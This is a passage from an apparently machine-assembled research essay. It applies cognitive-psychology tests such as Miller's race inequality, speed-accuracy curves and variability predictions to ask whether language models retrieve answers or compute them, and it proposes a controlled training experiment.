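P(both routes) + P(neither route) ≤ P(first alone) + P(second alone),

where each term is the chance of a correct answer within the budget. If the model guesses correctly 10% of the time, the limit in the example falls from 55% to 45%. A result of 50% would pass the uncorrected test and fail the corrected one. Multiple-choice questions, which make lucky guesses common, are a poor choice for this work.

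### Deadlines and variability

Miller's test uses the time at which a response arrives. In the speed-accuracy trade-off method, the experimenter decides when people must respond and measures how accuracy grows with the time allowed. A common description of the curve is

accuracy = *A* · (1 − e^(−(*t* − *δ*)/*τ*)) for *t* > *δ*,

where *δ* is the time before accuracy starts to rise, *τ* sets how slowly it rises, and *A* is the level it approaches. The method can separate slow retrieval from missing knowledge, which look alike at a single deadline.

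*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes a human example, in which Schneider and Anderson had people learn which person was in which place. When a person or place appeared in more of the facts, accuracy rose more slowly over time but approached the same level. Cao and colleagues gave language models similar facts in a prompt and varied the number of facts per item from 1 to 20. As the number increased, the models still recognised the true facts but increasingly accepted false combinations of a person and a place. Cao and colleagues measured the models' yes-or-no answers, not how accuracy grew over time.

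Their measure of evidence would suit a study of deadlines. They took the logarithm of the probability of one response divided by that of the other. In the library problem this would be

evidence for the correct answer = log [P(82) / P(70)].

If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6 at one deadline and 0.9 and 0.05 at a later one, the evidence rises from −1.1 to 2.9. Unlike accuracy, this measure can show a growing preference before the answer changes.

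Two studies of token budgets show how easy it is to miss the rise in accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes accuracy with a curve of the same form, but with no starting delay, a *τ* of about 1,000 tokens, and an added term for errors that build up in long chains. Without that term, the curve starts at zero accuracy, yet in the same study Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 92% with its reasoning switched off and gained at most one point with it on. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 was already flat at 256 tokens, the smallest budget it tested. A useful study would need harder problems or much smaller budgets.

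It would also need a firm cut-off, because the reasoning-effort settings that many developers offer may barely change how much a model writes. In the study of basic mathematics, OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at every level and wrote only about 8% more tokens at the higher ones.

Deadlines can test for a race directly on a conflict problem. A run that gives 70 at several deadlines and later gives 82 counts against a pure race, unless the early answers were forced guesses. Researchers should examine individual runs, because an average can rise smoothly even if every run changes in one jump. The token budget study found that some runs on AIME problems converged and others never did, and the failures lowered the average at every budget.

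Rickard's prediction about variability also applies to the number of tokens a model writes. Suppose a model writes an average of 50 tokens when it retrieves an answer, with a standard deviation of 20, and 450 when it computes one, with a standard deviation of 100. If it chooses one route on each run, the overall standard deviation is 100 when it always computes, about 213 when it uses each route half the time, and 20 when it always retrieves.

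Language models suit this test better than people do in one respect, because a researcher can save a model at one stage of training and ask it the same question hundreds of times without giving it more practice. But a rise in variability would be weak evidence for selection, since a race in which memory retrieval is erratic could also produce it.

### A decisive experiment

No published study seems to have applied Miller's inequality or the variability test to a language model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, one of the two closest studies, relates token counts to people's average response times on each item, but both tests need the spread of token counts over repeated runs. The other, by Wang and colleagues, set memory against written reasoning but did not measure how well each could perform alone within a budget.

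A better experiment would start with a small model whose training data the researchers control. They could invent several thousand problems, each with a made-up name and a set of numbers, and train the model to associate each name with its answer. The model could then retrieve the answer from the name or compute it from the numbers. The researchers could use the same wording for five types of question.

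| Name of the problem | Numbers | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Missing | Retrieval |
| New | Given | Computation |
| Seen in training | Given, leading to the stored answer | Both routes, in agreement |
| Seen in training | Given, leading to a different answer | Both routes, in conflict |
| New | Missing | Neither, so only guesses |

This design avoids separate instructions for each route and includes the questions needed to correct for guessing. Psychologists have used a similar design, in which a neutral signal accompanies each informative one.

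The researchers would vary how often each named problem appears in training (for example, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times) and how many steps it takes to solve (for example, 2, 4 or 8). They should assign the frequencies at random, so that familiar problems don't also tend to be easier. The architectures make different predictions about the results of this experiment.

| | Race | Pooling | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
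| Routes agree, tight budget | Accuracy stays within Miller's limit | Accuracy can exceed the limit | Accuracy stays within the limit |
| More exposures | Retrieval finishes first more often | The stored answer gains support on every run | The model chooses retrieval on more runs |
| More steps | Retrieval takes over after fewer exposures | The stored answer has longer to affect the result | In Rickard's theory, retrieval takes over after the same number of exposures |
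| Routes conflict | The first answer to arrive stands | An early preference for the stored answer can reverse | The answer of the chosen route stands |

Accuracy above the limit, together with reversals on conflict problems, would be good evidence for pooling. If accuracy stayed within the limit and reversals were rare, the effect of extra steps would help distinguish a race from Rickard's kind of selection. Other kinds of selection could produce the same effect as a race, for example if retrieval were chosen more often when a problem looks long.

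Asking one model many questions is like running many trials with one person, so the researchers should train several copies of the model from different random starting points. The tutorial on Miller's test gives an example with 20 participants and 50 trials of each type, in which the true rates are 20% with both signals and 10% and 5% with each alone. The rate with both signals exceeds the sum of the other two by 5 percentage points. The test would detect this violation about 90% of the time, though that estimate is slightly optimistic according to the tutorial. The researchers should also fix the token budgets in advance, because testing many budgets makes them more likely to find a violation by chance.

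Because a model's memories and procedures share weights, training on the names could change how well it computes. To check, the researchers could train more copies without any named answers and compare them with the copies trained on those answers, using only the questions that require computation. If the two groups differ, learning the answers has changed the computation route, and the effect of more exposures is not due to memory alone.

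The format of the training examples is harder to get right. A model trained only on examples that give a full derivation before the answer may never learn to stop early, even when it has already retrieved the answer. Mixing in short answers would solve that problem, but it could teach the model to pick one format at the start, which would build in selection before the test began.
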